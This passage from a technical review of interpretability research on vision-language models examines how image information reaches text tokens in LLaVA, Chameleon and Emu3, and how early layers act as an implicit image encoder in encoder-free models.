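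Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that Chameleon uses a representation shared between images and language. The experiment shows that the rest of the model can use a word vector at an image position as information about that part of the picture. But because it overwrote the original vectors, it cannot show that Chameleon's own image tokens contain colour words in this form. It also tested only the four colours that Chameleon-7B could recognise reliably. The best conclusion is that the failed patch-label test is weak evidence against word-like image tokens in Chameleon, and that the evidence for them consists of the caption test and a very simple intervention.

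An intervention can also fail because of how its direction was built. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) revisits a direction in Chameleon-30B that separates image activations from text activations. Earlier attempts built it from 16 sequences of random token IDs, and the model seemed to be an exception to a causal effect seen elsewhere. The new version used 50 images, each converted to 1,024 tokens by Chameleon's own tokenizer and placed in a full sequence with text. Intervening on this direction affected the model's accuracy on reasoning tasks, even when the images were random pixels. The earlier failure therefore came from using sequences unlike those the model normally processes, not from a lack of meaningful images.

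## The route from image tokens to text tokens

A vision-language model generates its answer at text positions, so information about the image has to reach those positions from the image tokens. Only attention can move information between positions, so researchers can trace the route with attention knockout and activation patching. In LLaVA-type models, text tokens receive information from many image tokens. In Chameleon, and less clearly in Emu3, most of the image information passes through the single token that marks the end of the image.

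### The account from LLaVA-type models

Two papers from 2024 established the account of this route in LLaVA. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) studied LLaVA and a multimodal version of the small language model Phi-2, using 9,700 factual questions about pictures, such as "Which city is this building located in?" for a photograph of the Space Needle.

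"Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models" tests each question twice, first as written and then with a phrase like "Taj Mahal" in place of "this building". The replacement makes the picture irrelevant and lowers the probability of the original answer, "Seattle". The paper then copies activations from the first run into the second, one layer or a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the lost probability returns. In LLaVA-7B, the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 restored it. When the underlying language model answered text versions of the same questions, the MLPs in layers 4 to 7 restored it.

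To find where these early layers get their information, Basu and colleagues calculated what each image token contributes to the words "this building". In layer *l*, the contribution of image position *j* to text position *i* is

$$a_{ij}^{l} = \sum_{h} A_{ij}^{l,h}\,\bigl(x_j^{l-1}\,W_v^{l,h}\bigr)\,W_o^{l,h}$$

where $A_{ij}^{l,h}$ is the attention weight in head *h*, and the two matrices turn the image token's vector into what the head adds at position *i*. The contributions were largest in the first attention layer and came mainly from the last 36 or so of LLaVA's 576 image tokens. Attention in layers 16 and 17 then moved information from these words to the end of the question, where the answer forms.

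Basu and colleagues suggest that the late image tokens summarise the parts of the picture relevant to the question. This seems unlikely, because the image tokens come before the question and cannot attend to it. Before the language model's first attention layer, no image token has received information from another inside that model, so even a general summary at that point would have to come from CLIP. The image tokens are in reading order, and these 36 late tokens cover the bottom row and a half of the picture. Basu and colleagues measured the contributions of these tokens but did not block the tokens themselves. Neo and colleagues later found that LLaVA-1.5 depends mostly on the tokens at and around an object.

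The evidence for the role of the early MLPs is better, because editing them changes the model's factual answers. Basu and colleagues altered one matrix in a single early MLP to correct LLaVA's wrong answers to about 450 questions. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Editing middle or late layers worked less well.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested the routes by blocking them with attention knockout. They used four LLaVA models and six types of question from GQA, with an average of 920 questions per type. The models answered nearly all of these questions correctly. For each layer, they applied the knockout to a window of nine layers around it and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer. The table gives their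 results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

| Attention blocked | Layers where it mattered | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question reading from image | About 0–4 | −60% on average |
| Question reading from image | Around 10 | −21% on average for four types of question, less for two |
| Last position reading from question | Middle layers | Up to −30% |
| Last position reading from image | None in particular | Almost none, except slightly for one type |

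The picture's content therefore reaches the answer mainly through the question tokens. To see what moved in each stage, Zhang and colleagues split the image tokens into those that overlapped an object named in the question and the rest. Blocking the rest caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object's tokens caused most of the later one. They conclude that the model first passes general information about the scene to the question tokens and then adds details of the relevant objects. When they applied the logit lens to the last position, the answer's probability rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers, just after the second stage. The answer first appeared in lower case, and later layers capitalised it.

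The division into two stages is approximate. With a window of nine layers, a drop at layer 10 could come from any layer from 6 to 14. The tokens outside the named objects also usually outnumber those inside, so blocking them removes more of the input, whatever they contain. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed less early flow from these tokens than the 13B version.

Later work on LLaVA supports the general route. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) divided the information that predicts the answer into parts available from the image alone, from the text alone, from either, or only from both together. Blocking attention from the question to the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B increased the part available from the image alone, as expected if the information could not leave the image tokens.

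The timing may differ in other adapter-based models. *FlowMM* (2025) found that text and image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B pay little attention to each other in the early layers, where blocking attention did the most damage in LLaVA-1.5-13B. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a small amount of attention may carry something important. Attention scores measure how strongly one position attends to another, while knockouts measure how much the answer depends on that attention.

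### Image and text stay apart in Chameleon and Emu3

All of these models have a pretrained encoder and a pretrained language model. Serra and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) extended the question to models trained from scratch. They compared Chameleon and Emu3 with LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. They tested Chameleon at 7B and at a larger size, which they call 34B but Meta released as 30B.

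They first measured the modality gap, the separation between image and text tokens in activation space, by computing the median cosine similarity between image and text vectors at each layer for 10,000 captioned pictures from Flickr30k. In both Chameleon models the similarity stayed below 0.10, so the two kinds of vector were nearly at right angles throughout. Emu3 and LLaVA both started at about 0.2, but Emu3 fell to around 0 in its last layers, while LLaVA rose to 0.5. Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U behaved like LLaVA.

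Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors, so Serra and colleagues also grouped the vectors into clusters with an algorithm that looks for dense regions. They then scored how far each cluster contained a single modality:

$$\text{homogeneity} = 1 - \frac{H(M \mid C)}{H(M)}$$

Here *M* is the modality of a token, *C* its cluster, and *H* the entropy, or uncertainty. The score is 1 if you can always determine from a token's cluster whether it is image or text, and 0 if the cluster gives no information about this. Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 at every layer. LLaVA's score started close to 1 and fell to about 0.6 in its later layers.

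The direction that separates the modalities in the larger Chameleon affects only some kinds of reasoning. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, intervening along it at a middle layer lowered accuracy by 33.6 percentage points on a navigation task, but by only 0.4 points on a Boolean expressions task. The same pattern appeared in the other models tested, so it is not specific to models with a wide gap between the modalities.

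### A token with both attention and content

Because images and text are so far apart in Chameleon, it is unclear how the text gets information from the picture. Serra and colleagues reasoned that text positions should attend strongly to a token on the main route, and that the token should contain information about what the picture shows.

They tested the first property with 10,000 ImageNet photographs of animals, 100 from each of 100 classes, each followed by the words "This animal is a". At each layer, they added up the attention that each position in the image part of the prompt, including the end-of-image token, received from all the text after the image, and averaged this over the heads. They then divided by the total for all these positions to get each position's share. In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40–50% of this attention between layers 2 and 6, and at least 15–20%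 in the second half of the model. In Emu3, its share exceeded 30–40% after layer 10. In LLaVA, it received 10–20% up to layer 13 and less than 10% after that, with the rest spread over the image tokens.

In Chameleon-7B, however, the last image token, directly before the end-of-image token, received between 66% and 86% of the attention in the middle and final layers, so attention alone would not make the end-of-image token the obvious candidate. In Emu3, a few tokens that state the image's size also received up to 40% in some layers.

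The second test ruled these tokens out. It used the neighbourhood overlap, which has the general form

$$\chi_k^{l} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\,\mathcal{N}_k^{l}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^{gt}(i)\,\bigr|, \qquad k = 30$$

where *n* is the number of images, $\mathcal{N}_k^{l}(i)$ is the set of nearest neighbours of image *i* at layer *l*, and $\mathcal{N}^{gt}(i)$ is the set of images in its class. If 12 of a zebra photograph's 30 neighbours are zebras, it scores 0.4. With 100 classes of equal size, chance would give about 0.01.

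The end-of-image token's score rose above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and above 0.25 in Emu3 after the first few layers and stayed high. Scores for the last image token and the size tokens stayed near zero. Chameleon's other image tokens carried class information in the early layers but gradually lost it after layer 10. In LLaVA, the ordinary image tokens stayed above 0.4, while the end-of-image token started at about 0.2 and fell below 0.1. Serra and colleagues got much the same results on MS-COCO, using similarity between captions in place of class labels.

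Finding information at a token does not show that the model uses it. In Janus, the end-of-image token and the ordinary image tokens both already had high overlap with the classes in the earliest layers, yet blocking the end-of-image token made almost no difference.

### Blocking the token

Serra and colleagues applied two knockouts to 2,000 examples for each model and task. The first blocked the text's attention to the end-of-image token, and the second blocked its attention to all the image tokens before that one. The table shows what share of its normal score each model kept on MS-COCO captions and on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, with raw scores in brackets.

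| Model | Captions: end-of-image blocked | Captions: image tokens blocked | Questions: end-of-image blocked | Questions: image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 8% (0.04 of 0.48) | 56% (0.27) | 49% (0.25 of 0.51) | 78% (0.40) |
| Chameleon-34B | 2% (0.01 of 0.47) | – | 66% (0.39 of 0.59) | – |
| Emu3 | 52% (0.33 of 0.63) | 86% (0.54) | 84% (0.48 of 0.57) | 74% (0.42) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99% (0.97 of 0.98) | 1% (0.01) | 100% (0.80 of 0.80) | 0% (0.00) |
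| Pixtral | 100% (0.68 of 0.68) | 1% (0.01) | 97% (0.77 of 0.79) | 47% (0.37) |
| Janus | 98% (0.42 of 0.43) | 2% (0.01) | 100% (0.51 of 0.51) | 0% (0.00) |
| VILA-U | 100% (0.61 of 0.61) | 3% (0.02) | 101% (0.72 of 0.71) | 55% (0.39) |

Chameleon-7B and LLaVA showed nearly opposite results on captioning. Blocking the text's attention to the end-of-image token made Chameleon's captions nearly worthless, even though the text could still attend to every image token. The same knockout hardly changed LLaVA's captions, which failed completely when the text could not attend to the image tokens.

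However, some information in Chameleon-7B does travel directly from image tokens to text tokens. When the text tokens could reach the image only through the end-of-image token, captions lost 44% of their score and answers to questions lost 22%. In the animal test, the same knockout barely changed the overlap with the correct classes, which was 0.47 compared with 0.46 normally. Blocking the end-of-image token reduced the overlap to 0.01. The identity of the main object may pass entirely through the end-of-image token, while some finer detail takes the direct route.

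Emu3 fits the account less well. Its VQAv2 score fell further when the image tokens were blocked (to 0.42) than when the end-of-image token was blocked (to 0.48). This contradicts the paper's summary, which states that blocking the image tokens causes the smaller decline in both native models. The summary also puts Emu3's loss from blocking the end-of-image token at roughly 50% across tasks, but the actual losses were 16% on VQAv2, 48% on MS-COCO, 55% on Flickr30k and 31% in the animal test. Calling the end-of-image token the "main route for captions" in Emu3 would be fair, but "narrow gate" overstates its role.

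VQAv2 scores are also hard to interpret after a knockout, because a model can get many answers right from the question alone. Pixtral and VILA-U still scored 0.37 and 0.39 with all image tokens blocked, although their captions had become useless. Emu3's two scores are not far above this range. LLaVA and Janus scored 0.00, which is probably lower than they would score by guessing from the question. This suggests that the knockout disrupted their output altogether, beyond hiding the image.

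The same concern applies to single tokens that normally receive a lot of attention. Blocking the last image token in Chameleon-7B reduced the caption score from 0.48 to 0.32, although that token carries almost no information about the image's class. (The paper's appendix states that no special token except the end-of-image token plays a significant role, which is true of the larger Chameleon but not of the 7B model.) The last image token may hold something that the overlap test did not detect, or removing so much attention may disturb the model regardless of what the token contains. In the second case, part of the damage from blocking the end-of-image token might have the same cause.

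### Replacing what the token contains

Activation patching avoids this problem because it leaves the attention in place and changes only the content. Serra and colleagues chose 20 animal classes in 10 pairs, such as flamingo and great grey owl, with 100 images of each. They recorded the end-of-image vector at one layer for a picture of one animal in a pair, inserted it at the same place while the model processed a picture of the other animal, and looked at the next word after "This animal is a".

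The inserted animal became more probable than the one in the picture in about 90% of cases for both Chameleon models and 75% for Emu3, but almost never in LLaVA. The similarity between the patched run's word probabilities and those for the inserted animal's picture peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3.

This is the best evidence that the end-of-image token matters because of the content it carries. However, the test covers only the identity of a single animal. It also counts a success whenever one animal's name becomes more probable than the other's, even if the model would have written a third word. It doesn't show whether the token also carries the number of animals, their positions or any printed text.

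The effect appeared only when the patch came after roughly the first 30% of the layers, around layer 10 in Chameleon-7B. Before that, the end-of-image token is presumably still collecting information from the picture, so later layers can add information about the original animal after the patch.

*Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) provides an independent check on this timing. Ogata and Nakashima added strong random noise to all of Chameleon's image tokens after a single layer and asked the model, "Is this alive?" Normal accuracy was 87.1%, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 64.5%. Noise at any layer up to 7 reduced accuracy to exactly that level. With noise at layer 8, accuracy was 68.5%, and by layer 11 it had recovered to 91.1%. The answer therefore no longer depended on the image tokens from about layer 11. This agrees well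 with the patching result if they used the 7B version of Chameleon.

They did not test whether the information had moved to the end-of-image token, the question, or both, so the result confirms when it leaves the image tokens but not the route it takes.

### Three proposed causes

Serra and colleagues attribute the gate to three factors acting together. Training a model to generate images as well as text may lead it to keep the two apart. When a model is trained from scratch, its image representations don't have to fit those of an existing language model. The VQ-GAN codes describe local visual detail, so they start out further from language than the output of a CLIP-type encoder.

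Chameleon and Emu3 have all three factors, while LLaVA and Pixtral have none. Janus and VILA-U were trained to generate images and still use many image tokens, so image output alone is not enough to produce a gate. VILA-U is the stronger counterexample because Janus has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, so the vectors it reads from a photograph never have to support generation. VILA-U also uses discrete codes, so discrete codes alone are not enough either.

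But image output could still be necessary. Separating the effect of training from scratch from that of low-level codes would require a model with only one of them, and none of the six qualifies. Such a model could be a pretrained language model that learned to use VQ-GAN codes, or a model trained from scratch on features aligned with text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) may provide the first kind. It describes a family of open text models extended to images and compares two tokenizers on its training images. An ordinary photograph takes about 8,700 codes with the Emu3 tokenizer and 2,200 with the newer Emu3.5 tokenizer. If the multimodal version started from the text model's weights, applying the same knockouts to it would show whether low-level codes can produce a gate without training from scratch.

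The evidence on natively multimodal models is also limited, because it comes from only two model families, one of which is Emu3. Emu3's developers released separate versions for generating and understanding images, so Serra and colleagues trained the generation version to do both. They used 37,500 examples from VQAv2 and MS-COCO and 150,000 visual instructions compiled for LLaVA. Emu3's weaker gate might therefore reflect its original training, this extra training, or both. Testing the released understanding version would help to settle this.

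Evidence from LLaVA models further weakens the proposed link between the gate and the modality gap. Serra and colleagues argue that a wide gap makes a model more likely to develop a special channel between the modalities. But LLaVA's image and text tokens also form almost entirely separate clusters in its early layers, and Zhang and colleagues found that much of the transfer from image to question in other LLaVA models happens early. If the same is true of LLaVA-OneVision, image information can reach text through many tokens while the modalities are still separate.

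### Training the gate away

Serra and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is the most informative one on architecture as a cause, though they present it mainly as a way to make models more robust. They fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples, half visual instructions and half VQAv2 questions, while preventing the text from attending to the end-of-image token. A control run used the same examples with every token visible. Both runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each run took fewer than 120 updates, with 128 examples per update.

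Before this training, blocking the end-of-image token caused a large drop in score, especially on captions. During masked fine-tuning, the score with the token blocked rose close to the normal score on both MS-COCO and VQAv2, while the normal score stayed roughly constant. The gap remained in the control run, so the masking caused the change rather than the additional examples.

The models kept the same image codes, transformer and end-of-image token throughout, and they had still been trained from scratch to generate both images and text. Yet a short round of further training was enough for other tokens to take over, so the architecture allows distributed communication. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the gate as a "structural consequence" of training a generator jointly on text and low-level image codes. The gate looks more like a solution that such models tend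 to learn and keep using while it works.

Architecture could still make this solution more likely. The end-of-image token comes after the whole image and can attend to all of it, and the model does not have to predict another image code there, so the token is a convenient place to collect the information needed for text. But LLaVA also has such a token and hardly uses it, perhaps because CLIP's features already describe much of the image.

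The experiment also shows only that the fine-tuned models can work without the end-of-image token. They might go back to using it whenever it is visible. Repeating the patching test with the token visible would show whether they do, since the inserted animal should no longer change the answer if the route has moved. Measuring the modality gap again would also help, because if it were as wide as before, it could not be what forces information through one token.

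### Encoder-free models

Gemma-4 12B has two of the three proposed causes. It was trained from scratch and receives nearly raw image patches, but it does not generate images. Ogata and Nakashima found the 20 main directions of variation for image vectors and for text vectors, then averaged the cosines of the angles between the two sets. A score of 1 would mean that images and text vary along the same directions. In Gemma-4 12B, the score rose from 0.06 at the input to 0.53 at layer 19. In Chameleon, it never exceeded 0.091. Random directions in Gemma's activation space average 0.061, so Chameleon was close to chance.

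Training from scratch on low-level input therefore does not always keep images and text as far apart as they are in Chameleon. The difference might come from image output or discrete codes, and the two models also differ in age, data and size. Ogata and Nakashima's measure subtracts each modality's average vector before comparing the two modalities, so Gemma's image and text tokens could still form separate clusters even though they vary along similar directions.

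The overlap also doesn't show how image information reaches the text tokens in Gemma-4 12B. Finding out would require blocking or patching the token after the image, as in Chameleon. The boundary tokens of Inkling-Small, which Harwath and colleagues describe as trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, audio, images and video, are also worth testing. A gate in either model would show that a model can have one without generating images. If neither had a gate, it would be more plausible that image output or discrete codes help cause one, though other differences between the models could also explain the result.

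## Early layers that act as an image encoder

In LLaVA-1.5, an image passes through CLIP's 24 layers before it reaches the language model. Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small have no such encoder but can still answer questions about photographs, so some part of the transformer must do the image encoding that CLIP does in LLaVA. The evidence suggests that roughly the first quarter of the layers does this.

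### Stages in adapter-based models

Researchers often divide the language model in an adapter-based system into stages by depth. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, looked for these stages in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT (8B) and Qwen2-VL-7B by changing the question while keeping the picture the same. They showed each model photographs of dogs and asked whether the image showed an animal, with an instruction to answer yes or no. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the dog's breed from the vector at the last position. They then tried the same classifiers on three kinds of altered question:

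- a rewording with the same meaning, such as "feature" for "show"
- a change of concept, "plane" for "animal", which makes the correct answer "no"
- a change of answer format, from yes or no to 1 or 0

A classifier should fail at layers where the vector depends on whatever changed. In LLaVA-1.5, accuracy stayed fairly stable under rewording in layers 1 to 4. It then became sensitive to wording, and replacing "show" with "feature" cut it by about 40% at layer 13. In deeper layers, accuracy recovered for rewordings but stayed low for "plane". With the new answer format, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell, which suggests that the model determines the answer before it prepares the corresponding word.

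| Stage | LLaVA-1.5 (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in the picture | 1–4 | 1 |
| Combining it with the question's wording | 5–11 (also given as 5–13) | 2–10 |
| Reaching an answer | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Formatting the answer | 16–32 | 21–28 |

The stages in LLaVA-NeXT closely matched those in LLaVA-1.5, although LLaVA-NeXT has about four times as many image tokens, different instruction data and a language model with different pretraining data. Yu and Lee conclude that the order of the stages is stable and that the architecture of the base language model determines where they fall. The second conclusion has weaker support because Qwen2-VL differs from the LLaVA models in its image encoder and training as well as its language model, and three models are too few to isolate the cause.

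The classifiers use only the last position, so they can't show how the image tokens change. A classifier may also fail after a rewording because the whole vector has shifted, even if the breed is still recoverable from it.

Adapter-based models are also often said to mix images and text late, but how late depends on the measure. The usual example is Venhoff and colleagues' layer 18 of 26. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for PaliGemma-3B, where attention to the image tokens peaks at layer 16 of 18. This is weak support, because the study used only 100 to 200 samples and gives inconsistent numbers for the attention heads it removed (5, 20 and 50 in one place, 5, 10 and 50 or 5, 10 and 20 in others). In Zhang and colleagues' knockouts, the question tokens in LLaVA-1.5-13B already depended on the image in about the first five layers,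 which is possible because CLIP has already encoded the image by then.

### How text affects image tokens in Gemma-4 12B

A separate encoder gives the same output for a picture whatever text comes with it. Harwath and colleagues reasoned that if the early layers of an encoder-free model act as an encoder, the image tokens in those layers should hardly depend on the text either.

They ran 797 MS-COCO photographs through Gemma-4 12B, which has 48 layers. They paired each photograph once with blank text, once with its own caption, and 60 times with captions from other photographs, and averaged the results of those 60 runs. They used CKA to compare the image tokens at each layer with those from the blank-text run. The similarity stayed close to 1 until layer 12 and then dropped rapidly.

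Audio gave a similar result. Harwath and colleagues took 1,000 speech recordings and changed the text prompt, the accompanying picture, or both. In Gemma-4 12B, the CKA of the audio tokens stayed well above 0.9 until layer 12 and declined gradually over the remaining layers. In Inkling-Small, which has 42 layers, context by contrast had almost no effect on the image tokens until layer 10 and only a slight effect after that, while the audio tokens barely changed before the last layer.

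CKA can miss one kind of change, however. Suppose that a prompt adds the same vector *s* to the representation of every input, so that $z_i = x_i + s$. CKA subtracts the mean first, and

$$z_i - \bar{z} = (x_i + s) - (\bar{x} + s) = x_i - \bar{x}$$

The score is therefore 1, however large *s* is. In the speech experiment, every recording received the same transcription prompt, so the score could not detect any effect common to all recordings. Averaging over 60 unrelated captions creates a similar problem, because the average mostly keeps what the captions have in common. The run with matching captions is the strictest test, since each photograph gets a different text. It also gave high similarity up to layer 12, so the main finding probably holds, but the early layers may still respond to text in a uniform way.

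### When token order makes the result automatic

Image tokens that stay stable when the text changes are evidence of an image encoder only if they could have attended to the text. In LLaVA-1.5 they cannot, because the image comes first and attention is causal. Changing the text would leave their CKA at exactly 1 in all 32 layers of Vicuna, so this result would not show that Vicuna acts as an image encoder. Shanbhag and colleagues report that image tokens in Qwen2-VL-2B do not attend to text at all, and interpret this as a sign of structural bias. However, their prompts also put the image first, so the causal mask alone would produce the same result.

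The test does work for Gemma-4 12B, because its usual layout puts text first, then images, then audio. Image tokens can't attend to the audio that follows them, so Harwath and colleagues did not test whether different audio changes them. The model's sliding-window attention is also unlikely to explain the stability, because the sixth layer appears to attend across the whole sequence and the image tokens stay stable for several layers after it.

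Token order also affects how image information reaches the answer. In LLaVA, the information travels mainly through the question tokens. In Gemma-4 12B's usual layout, the question comes before the image, so the question tokens cannot attend to the image, whatever the model has learned. The information has to travel through positions after the image instead.

### Encoding each modality separately

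High similarity does not show that the remaining differences are unimportant, since a small change in a vector can alter an answer. Harwath and colleagues tested this with OmniBench, a set of 1,142 multiple-choice questions that each come with a picture and a recording. The questions should be answerable only by using both. For each one, the procedure was:

1. Run the text, picture and recording through the model in three separate passes. In each pass, fill the places of the other two with padding, so that every token keeps its position.
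2. Stop at a chosen layer and join the three sets of vectors in the model's usual order.
3. Run the joined sequence through the remaining layers and read the answer.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Joined at or before about layer 12 | Lowest accuracy when joined later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B | 40.4% | Close to normal | 25% (chance) |
| Inkling-Small | 43.8% | Close to normal | About 37% |

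Both models do this task as well as usual without exchanging information between modalities in their first 12 layers. This result is stronger evidence than the similarity scores because it is based on the models' answers.

It is still a fairly coarse test. For a score near 40% on 1,142 questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.404 \times 0.596}{1142}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points. Gemma-4 12B normally scores only about 15 points above chance, so a small benefit from early mixing could go unnoticed. OmniBench may also contain few questions that require it. A question about one tiny object in a crowded picture might be a better test, because knowing the question early could help the model preserve the right detail.

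Gemma's eventual fall to chance is unsurprising, because if the modalities are combined only at the very end, the position that produces the answer has almost no opportunity to use information from the picture or the recording. The start of the decline, at around layer 12, is more informative. Inkling-Small's 37% is harder to explain. Much of that score might come from the question and answer options alone, and running the model without the picture and recording would test this.

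### Boundary tokens in Inkling-Small

Inkling-Small's image and audio tokens hardly change with context, yet its accuracy falls when the modalities are joined after layer 12. To find out why, Harwath and colleagues compared the vectors from the separate passes with those from a normal run, one segment at a time. The vectors for image, audio and question tokens remained similar at every layer, but those for the boundary tokens, which mark where one segment ends and another begins, became much less similar after layer 12.

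Harwath and colleagues suggest that Inkling-Small stores its cross-modal context mainly in these boundary tokens. This would resemble Chameleon's end-of-image gate, although Inkling-Small does not generate images.

The CKA result shows that boundary tokens receive information from other modalities, but not that they hold most of it or that the answer depends on them. A boundary token is the same in every input, so the differences in its vector between inputs come from other tokens. Most of the variation in an image token's vector comes from the image itself. The same amount of added context will therefore usually reduce CKA much more at a boundary token than at an image token.

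Activation patching could settle this. One could run Inkling-Small normally but, after layer 12, replace only the boundary tokens with those from the separate passes. If accuracy fell to about 37%, the boundary tokens would account for the loss. If it stayed near 43.8%, the model would have to be using another route.

### Matched models with and without an encoder

Experiments on Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small cannot show that the missing encoder causes this behaviour, because neither model has a counterpart that differs only in having an encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* provides a better comparison by training two families of sparse language models, with 1.1 to 44 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same number of image tokens. One family has a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder, which is trained further with the language model, while the other receives projected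 image patches.

The study measured the cosine similarity between each image token and its input vector at every layer. In models without an encoder, image tokens moved away from their inputs much earlier than in models with one, across model sizes. Text tokens followed nearly the same path in both families. The result fits Krojer and colleagues' finding that image tokens in adapter-based models change little in the early layers. This comparison is the best evidence that removing the encoder moves visual processing into the early transformer layers, though a change in a vector doesn't show what the model has computed.

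The two families also differ in how image tokens attend to one another, which is bidirectional in the encoder-free models and causal in the encoder-based ones. When the encoder-free models used causal attention instead, they needed only about 1% more compute on average to reach the same loss on image-text data. The attention pattern is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference in performance, though it could have a larger effect on how early the image tokens change.

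Each token in these models passes through only a few of 256 small expert networks per layer. In the four largest sizes, the image tokens of the encoder-free models were spread less evenly across the experts, which would be consistent with some experts having specialised in vision. If so, particular experts, as well as particular layers, may be part of what replaces the encoder.

The amount of training matters too. In the encoder-free 8B model, attention to image tokens at layer 12 rose from 0.217 to 0.645 while its loss on image-text data dropped sharply. In the matching model with an encoder, attention to the image was high both before and after this period. Anyone who studied the encoder-free model before the drop might wrongly conclude that its architecture makes little use of images.

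### What the early layers do not recover

Harwath and colleagues also tested Gemma-4 12B's early layers directly as an image encoder. They took image features from layer 10, which scored best overall among the first 12 layers, and evaluated them on ten image-only tasks from the MIEB-Lite benchmark. The table shows scores for six of the tasks and the overall average, with the encoders SigLIP2-base and DINOv2-base for comparison.

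| Task | Gemma-4 12B, layer 10 | SigLIP2-base | DINOv2-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 71.9 | 79.5 | 75.9 |
| Satellite images | 83.2 | 86.4 | 81.7 |
| Tumour tissue | 72.7 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| Traffic signs | 48.1 | 80.8 | 53.5 |
| Pet breeds | 53.7 | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| Dog breeds (clustering) | 50.4 | 79.6 | 85.7 |
| Average of all ten | 58.4 | 73.6 | 70.1 |

Gemma's early layers do nearly as well as the encoders on textures, satellite images and tissue samples, where an image's general appearance reveals a lot. They do much worse at distinguishing breeds. Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain this, since the first 12 layers contain 2.73 billion parameters, far more than either encoder. Gemma might identify breeds in later layers, after the modalities have begun to mix. In that case, visual recognition would continue past the stable stage.

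The most detailed evidence on what the early layers compute comes from audio. Gemma-4 12B takes in raw sound samples, but by layer 3 its representations closely match a standard description of the energy at each frequency. Information about speech sounds peaks at layer 8 and about words at layer 9, while information about sentence meaning grows from layer 10. Dedicated speech encoders build up from sounds to words in a similar order. Gemma's early layers match these encoders at identifying speakers and emotions but are worse at transcription, with a word error rate of 9.6% compared with 3.6% for HuBERT Large.

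The audio function also seems separable from the rest of the model. Harwath and colleagues trained small 12-layer networks to reproduce the outputs of Gemma's first 12 layers on about 8,000 hours of audio. A network with 200 million parameters, about 7% of the original size, kept most of the performance on speech tasks. They did not repeat this for images, so it is unknown whether the image function can be extracted as easily.

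To find out what a pretrained encoder contributes, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured how much a model's loss on text depends on the image. They scored the same text with the real image, with its 32 × 32 pixel blocks shuffled, and with a plain grey image. They then split the image's contribution in two:

$$\underbrace{L_{\text{grey}} - L_{\text{real}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{L_{\text{grey}} - L_{\text{shuffled}}}_{\text{global information}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{real}}}_{\text{layout information}}$$

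Global information, such as colours and textures, survives the shuffling. Layout information depends on how the blocks are arranged and includes most of what a model needs to read printed text. The next table gives the losses on document images, in nats per text token, for a 323M-parameter language model after 40 billion training tokens.

| Image input | Grey | Shuffled | Real | Layout information |
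|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear patch embedding | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 0.06 |
| Frozen SigLIP 2 encoder | 1.75 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A gain of 0.70 nats means the correct arrangement roughly doubles the probability of each text token on average ($e^{0.70} \approx 2.0$). Without an encoder, the increase is only about 6%. On shuffled images, the two versions had almost the same loss for five of the six image types tested, so the encoder's advantage comes almost entirely from using the layout. The same gap appears in answers to questions about documents, where seeing the image improved accuracy on digits by 27.5 percentage points with the encoder but by only 1.7 to 3.4 points in the encoder-free models.

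Ge and colleagues also put a randomly initialized, trainable copy of the SigLIP 2 architecture in front of a 158M-parameter language model. After 8 billion tokens, this encoder had 0.007 nats of layout information on documents, compared with 0.018 for the simple patch embedding and 0.47 for the frozen pretrained encoder. Early in training, then, the benefit comes from the encoder's pretraining, not from the extra module. The randomly initialized encoder might catch up with longer training.

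Large encoder-free models recover most of this ability. On the same documents, Ge and colleagues measured 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information in Gemma-4 12B, depending on its version and settings. Recent encoder-based models had 0.65 to 0.82 nats, and LLaVA-1.5 had only 0.19. Some gap may remain, since Gemma-4 12B had 0.20 nats less than the encoder-based Gemma 4 26B-A4B when both used about 260 image tokens and the same prompt format, though the models also differ in size.

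These figures come from the whole model's loss, so they do not show which layers read the text. Layout information takes a long time to learn without a pretrained encoder, and Gemma-4 12B has learned a good deal of it. Its early layers are weak at telling breeds apart, but nobody has measured how much of the reading happens in those layers.

### Converting depth between models

An implicit encoder makes it harder to compare layers between models. Suppose that a mechanism lies at a fraction *r* of the way through LLaVA's language model. In an encoder-free model with *N* layers, of which the first *E* serve as the encoder, the corresponding layer would be

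$$l = E + r(N - E)$$

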